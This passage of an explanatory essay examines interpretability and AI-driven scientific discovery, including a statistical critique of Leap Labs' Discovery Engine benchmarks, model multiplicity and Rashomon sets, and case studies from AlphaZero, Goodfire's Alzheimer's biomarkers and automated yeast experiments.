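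But a network can have valid explanations other than the one its designer had in mind. The XOR network was deliberately built to compute the answer in two ways, and the subtraction algorithm also fits it perfectly, although nobody put it there. Marking an engine wrong for returning subtraction would mean judging it by the designer's intentions as well as by what the network computes. A fairer test would check the engine's predictions about what happens when we change particular neurons.

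Methods that succeed on compiled networks may fail on ordinary trained ones. A compiled network keeps its variables separate, but an ordinary network may spread one variable over many neurons or use several methods at once. Training a network to follow a chosen circuit makes it more realistic, but if the training rewards high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for that circuit, a high IIA is not independent evidence that the network contains only that circuit.

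### Four responses to multiple explanations

If several explanations remain, one response is to require only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Adolfi and colleagues take a pragmatic position of this kind and look for short descriptions that help people answer questions about a network and intervene in it. An engine built on this principle might report how much erasing ink lowers the slide network's malignancy score and which types of slide it tested. The report would not present this as the network's one true algorithm. This may be enough for the hospital, but two explanations that work equally well on the tested slides can give different predictions for slides from a new laboratory, so the report needs to state the limits of its evidence.

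Another response is to require an explanation to pass several independent tests. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging mechanistic claims along five dimensions. For an engine, this would mean reporting the circuit error, the IIA, the result on new slides and the result for a re-randomised network with every finding. The XOR network shows that this can help, because {p, q} passes in isolation but fails when we swap p in the full network. The tests must be different enough to catch different errors. For example, counting and subtracting both fit the whole hidden layer perfectly, so further swaps of that layer will never distinguish them.

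An engine could also report every valid explanation. For the XOR network, it would list {p, q} and {r, s}, which share no neurons. This matters when removing a behaviour, because switching off one circuit may leave another that still works. Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that includes at least one from every sufficient circuit. In the XOR network, p and r form such a set, so removing both leaves no working circuit. Finding a small necessary circuit is also intractable in general. For a large network, the engine would have to repeat its search with different starting points and removal orders, and report the circuits it found without claiming that the list is complete.

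The remaining option is to choose the simplest explanation, but which one is simplest can depend on how simplicity is measured. Both XOR circuits have two neurons, so counting neurons doesn't decide between them. The measure should also include the alignment map, or an explanation with a short algorithm could count as simple even if its map were extremely complicated. Even with an agreed measure, the results on circuit size mean that an engine usually couldn't prove it had found the simplest explanation.

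A trained network also may not work simply. Suppose the slide network responds to ink when there is any and to nuclei when there is none. If every test slide has ink, an engine built to favor simple rules would report only that the network responds to ink. It would do better to keep the longer rule as an alternative and request slides without ink.

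## Can an engine reveal facts about the world?

Knowing that the slide network responds to ink doesn't help a pathologist understand cancer. It could be valuable to learn that the network responds to an arrangement of cells no pathologist has described, if that arrangement is also associated with cancer in patients outside the collection. Leap Labs listed such discoveries among its aims in 2023, and by 2025 it had built a new product around them.

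### A tool that trains its own models

The first engine was meant to explain a model that the user supplied. The Discovery Engine takes a table of data instead and trains a model itself. Foxabbott and colleagues describe four stages:

1. The software prepares the data. It scales the columns, turns categories into numbers, fills in missing values, and removes duplicates and outliers.
2. It trains several kinds of model, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. It keeps the model that performs best. It never starts from a pretrained model, so that the patterns can come only from the user's data.
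3. It extracts patterns from this model.
4. It produces a report with statistics for each pattern. A language model then compares the patterns with the scientific literature.

A pattern is a set of conditions on some columns that implies something interesting about the target, the column the model predicts. For example, the target's average might be higher under these conditions, or its values more spread out. The engine labels a pattern a discovery if the data strongly support it, and a hypothesis if the model predicts it by extrapolating from the data.

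This design avoids two difficulties of the original plan, because the columns need no labelling and the company chooses the architectures itself. But the training seed is now part of the tool. A scientist who uploads a table of blood tests wants facts about a disease, and those facts can't depend on random numbers inside the software. The company's old demand for consistency therefore makes sense here, even across different starting weights for the model. Foxabbott and colleagues do not report whether the engine finds the same patterns when retrained with another seed.

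The company's white paper, *The Discovery Engine* (2025), claims that the system explores possible insights "free of bias and assumptions" and needs only hundreds of samples. The first claim is too strong. A rule for removing outliers rests on the assumption that extreme values are likely to be errors, but in a medical table those values may come from the sickest patients.

### Two blood tests for hepatitis C

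The company's clearest example concerns AST and ALP, two enzymes that doctors measure in blood to check the liver. The engine found that people were much more likely to have hepatitis C if their AST was in the top fifth of the sample and their ALP was between 50 and 66 units per litre. On its own, ALP in this range was associated with a lower risk. Foxabbott and colleagues cite earlier work that links ALP to the infection only above 120 units, and suggest that the two enzymes may interact in a previously unknown way.

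Their significance test compares the people who meet the conditions with the whole sample, so it does not test for this interaction. For example, a sample might contain 615 people, 75 of them infected. Of the 123 people with AST in the top fifth, 60 might be infected. If a third of those 123 have ALP in the range and ALP makes no difference, about 20 of those 41 people will be infected. That is 49 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in the whole sample, and the p-value would be below one in a billion even though ALP contributed nothing. A better test would take only the people with high AST and compare those whose ALP is in the range with those whose ALP is outside it.

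Missing values could also produce such a pattern. *IHCP* (Fan, Lu and Sun, 2023), the study that the engine was competing with, used a public data set of 615 people, 18 of whom have no ALP value. Suppose that several of the 18 were infected and that the engine gave them all a typical value that happened to lie between 50 and 66. Part of the pattern would then reflect how the software fills gaps. Anyone with the public data and the engine's settings could check whether this happened by leaving out those 18 people.

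### The company's benchmark

Foxabbott and colleagues compared the engine's models with the best models from five published studies. R² is the share of variation in the target that a model accounts for, and RMSE (root mean squared error) is a typical size of the model's errors.

| Data | Measure | Published model | Discovery Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | Accuracy | 0.915 | 0.977 |
| Strength of concrete | RMSE (lower is better) | 3.26 | 0.28 |
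| Climate beliefs and behaviour, 4 targets | Average R² | 0.468 | 0.485 |
| Ozone, 15 targets | Average R² | 0.535 | 0.653 |
| Hearing loss | Accuracy | 0.891 | 0.893 |

By the company's count, the engine did better on 14 of the 15 ozone targets. The published ozone scores were baselines that their creators had offered for others to improve on. The engine did slightly worse than the original study on two of the four climate targets. For hearing loss, its accuracy was marginally higher, but its AUC (the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was lower, at 0.895 compared with 0.947.

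The hepatitis comparison may involve two different groups of patients. Fan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.994 on the public set of 615 people and 0.915 on a second set of 155 patients, where the model predicted whether a patient lived or died. The engine ranked the enzyme GGT among its three most important variables, and Fan and colleagues list GGT only in the larger set. If the engine used that set, 0.977 is lower than the published accuracy of 0.994.

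The 0.994 may itself be too high. The larger set has 540 blood donors and only 75 patients, so Fan and colleagues added 465 synthetic patients to make the groups equal. They made each one by blending real patients who resemble each other. They did this before dividing the data for testing, so a synthetic patient in the test portion could be a blend of real patients in the training portion.

### A tenfold improvement in concrete

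The engine's error for concrete is less than a tenth of the published one. Foxabbott and colleagues attribute the difference to complex relationships that the earlier model may have missed, but the two errors may not be in the same unit. The published figure is 3.26 megapascals (MPa), while the engine's 0.28 has no unit, and scaling is one of the engine's preparation steps. If the engine scaled the strengths by dividing them by their standard deviation, which is a common method, an error of 0.28 would equal 3.26 MPa when the standard deviation is about 11.6 MPa, and would be larger if the strengths vary more than that.

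The average absolute error fell by almost the same factor, from 2.35 to 0.21. A change of unit would do this, but a better model could too. An R² would show which happened, because it doesn't depend on the unit, but the benchmark gives none for concrete. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported errors of 3.57 and 4.01 MPa for their own models of high-performance concrete, though possibly on different data.

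Leakage is another possible explanation. It occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, for instance because the same concrete mix appears in both the training and test data at different ages. Even a model's own developers can find it hard to measure the effect of leakage. *HepDecide*, a 2026 study of a tool for liver disease, reports that the AUC of its cirrhosis model was 0.98 at first and 0.81 in a later evaluation with controls against leakage. Other parts of the procedure had also changed, and the surviving records don't show how much each change affected the AUC. It isn't known whether leakage affected the concrete result. Leap Labs could answer this by publishing the predictions in MPa and how it split the data.

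Even if every benchmark score is right, the scores measure how well the models predict, not whether the patterns are correct. A pattern that covers 40 people in a sample of 615 could be wrong with little effect on the model's accuracy. Prediction scores also don't test the step that extracts patterns from the model. Foxabbott and colleagues say only that this step uses "novel techniques". Because the engine may choose a tree-based model or a neural network, these techniques can't always rely on gradients, but outsiders can check little else about them.

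### Patterns found by searching

A p-value gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. This interpretation applies to a single pattern that somebody chose in advance, but the engine searches through a great many. The larger hepatitis table has 11 numerical measurements. If we divide each into tenths and let a condition be any run of neighbouring tenths, there are 54 possible conditions per measurement and 160,380 ways to combine two of them. If none of the measurements were related to hepatitis, about 8,000 of these combinations would still have a p-value below 0.05, and about 160 below 0.001.

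Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The simplest divides the threshold by the number of patterns examined, which here would require a p-value below about 0.0000003. Foxabbott and colleagues mention no correction. They describe using held-out data to check the model for overfitting, and say that the engine validates its discoveries "using the available data". If that data includes the rows in which the engine made the discoveries, the validation is circular.

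A scientist can get around the problem without knowing how the extraction works. They can hold back a third of the table's rows, upload the rest, and test each reported pattern on the rows they held back. They can also shuffle the target column and run the engine on the result. Any discoveries it reports there are false, and their number shows roughly how many to expect from chance in the real report.

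The climate pattern also rests on very few countries. In the engine's output, belief in climate change is particularly low among people with little trust in science who live in countries in the top tenth of a climate risk index. The study covered 4,635 people but only 55 countries, so the top tenth is about five or six countries. Anything else those countries have in common could produce the pattern. A test that treats every respondent as independent will greatly overstate the evidence, and testing on held-out respondents from the same countries won't reveal the error.

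The company also supports its patterns with earlier research. The patterns for concrete, ozone and hearing loss agree with what specialists already believed, which is mild evidence that the engine works but adds little to those fields. The hepatitis and climate patterns go beyond the literature, so they most need testing on new data. There appears to be no independent replication of the benchmark, and no published results for the engine from 2026. An undated AI Conference profile of Leap Labs lists two novel discoveries and 11 ongoing collaborations, but these are the company's own figures.

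### Good models that disagree

The published study of concrete ranked age first, followed by the ratio of water to cement, the amount of slag (a by-product of ironmaking) and the amount of water. The engine ranked the ratio of aggregate (sand and gravel) to cement first, then the ratio of coarse to fine aggregate, then slag. Age is missing from the engine's top three, which is odd because concrete keeps gaining strength for weeks after pouring.

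Foxabbott and colleagues consider the difference unsurprising, arguing that their network performs better and must have learned something the older model had not. That explanation depends on the disputed error of 0.28. If the two models are about equally accurate, their rankings could differ for reasons unrelated to concrete. The study also ranked the variables with Shapley values, while the engine used its own method. Separating the effect of the models from that of the ranking methods would require applying both methods to both models.

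The statistician Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, drew attention to this problem in 2001. If we want to predict something from the best 5 of 30 variables, there are 142,506 sets to choose from, and several may give almost the same error. Each set would lead us to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The usual name today is model multiplicity.

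Both water/cement and aggregate/cement fall when a mix contains more cement, so either can tell a model roughly how much cement there is. To see what follows, take an extreme case in which the two scaled ratios, x₁ and x₂, are always identical. Let strength be x₁ plus age x₃ plus noise, with the signs arranged so that higher values mean stronger concrete. Then every model of the form

f = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ + x₃

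makes the same predictions, whatever the value of a. One way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its column and see how much the average squared error rises. If every variable has a variance of 1, the results are:

| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both ratios together | Shuffle age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

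A researcher who trained only the first model would report that water/cement matters and aggregate/cement doesn't, while one who trained only the last would report the reverse, and both would have described their model faithfully. The table as a whole supports a more careful conclusion: age matters, and the two ratios matter as a pair, but the data can't separate their individual contributions.

Methods now exist that report importance over a whole set of good models. They start by defining the set, often called the Rashomon set:

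R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the family of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance, which gives the lowest and highest importance a variable has across the set of good models. In the example, if a can be anything from 0 to 1, the importance of each ratio ranges from 0 to 2 and the importance of age is exactly 2. If a variable's lowest importance is well above zero, every good model in the family relies on it. Later methods also repeat the analysis on resampled data, because the set of good models changes with the sample.

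The range depends on F and ε, which the user chooses. For linear models and small decision trees, researchers can calculate the range or even list all the good models. For neural networks, they can usually only train a sample of the good models, which may miss the extremes. The Discovery Engine already trains many models in its second stage, then keeps only the best. It could instead keep every model that performs nearly as well and report how many support each pattern.

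On the hepatitis data, different models agree better. AST was the most important variable for Fan and colleagues and one of the engine's top three. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* cites another study of the same public data, which ranked AST first and ALP second. The importance of AST is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Agreement among models still can't prove causation, since every good model of the slides would use ink if it predicted the labels well enough.

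### Testing a finding outside the model

Chess is an unusually clean test because the game a program learns is the real game. In work first released in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere looked for strategic ideas in the activations of AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself. They kept ideas that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. With so few players, some of the improvement could come from practice, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Still, the experiment shows that people can learn something from a model's internals that did not come from people.

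The interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model of DNA and its chemical marks. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features, identified with a sparse autoencoder and gradients, accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Goodfire had not expected this because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA.

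Its researchers then built a simple model that does not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of the training data, which came from 81 people. Finally, they tested the model on 25 people from a separate study.

| What the simple model uses | AUC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
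|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Replication in a second group of patients is much stronger evidence than a p-value from the data that suggested the pattern. Choosing 11 candidates out of 2,478 can produce false discoveries, but patterns that arose by chance in the first group are unlikely to recur in the second. If fragment length predicts Alzheimer's in new patients, that finding holds even if the explanation of Pleiades was unfaithful.

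The intervals are very wide and overlap, so a larger group could change the order. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which is a strong claim for a study of 25 people. The original post is more cautious, warning that fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with a confounding factor, and that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism. The simple model failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general.

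Scientists can also skip the opaque model and search for readable rules directly. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, trace this approach back to BACON, a program from 1977 that looked for constant combinations of measured quantities. Given planets' distances from the sun D and orbital periods P, it tried D/P, then D²/P, then the product of the two, D³/P². With Earth's distance and year as the units, these come to 0.44, 2.28 and 1.00 for Jupiter, and all three are 1 for Earth. Only D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. BACON's output needed no interpretation, but the program was not ready for complex real-world data.

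A recent system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connects this kind of search to a laboratory. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and produced 735 logical rules. Combining these rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model helped design the experiments, and robots did much of the work of testing hypotheses about five of the amino acids. One result was that the compound aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid. Wik (2026) stresses how little human intervention this took in the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, although people still handled some physical tasks and set the limits of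 the research.

The yeast experiments could show that a rule was wrong, which another pass through the original records could not do, but they are slower than the search that produced the rules. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. In mathematics a program can check a candidate with very little computation, whereas a biological test is expensive and gives only part of the answer. An engine that returns hundreds of patterns in a few hours therefore leaves scientists to decide which of them to test.
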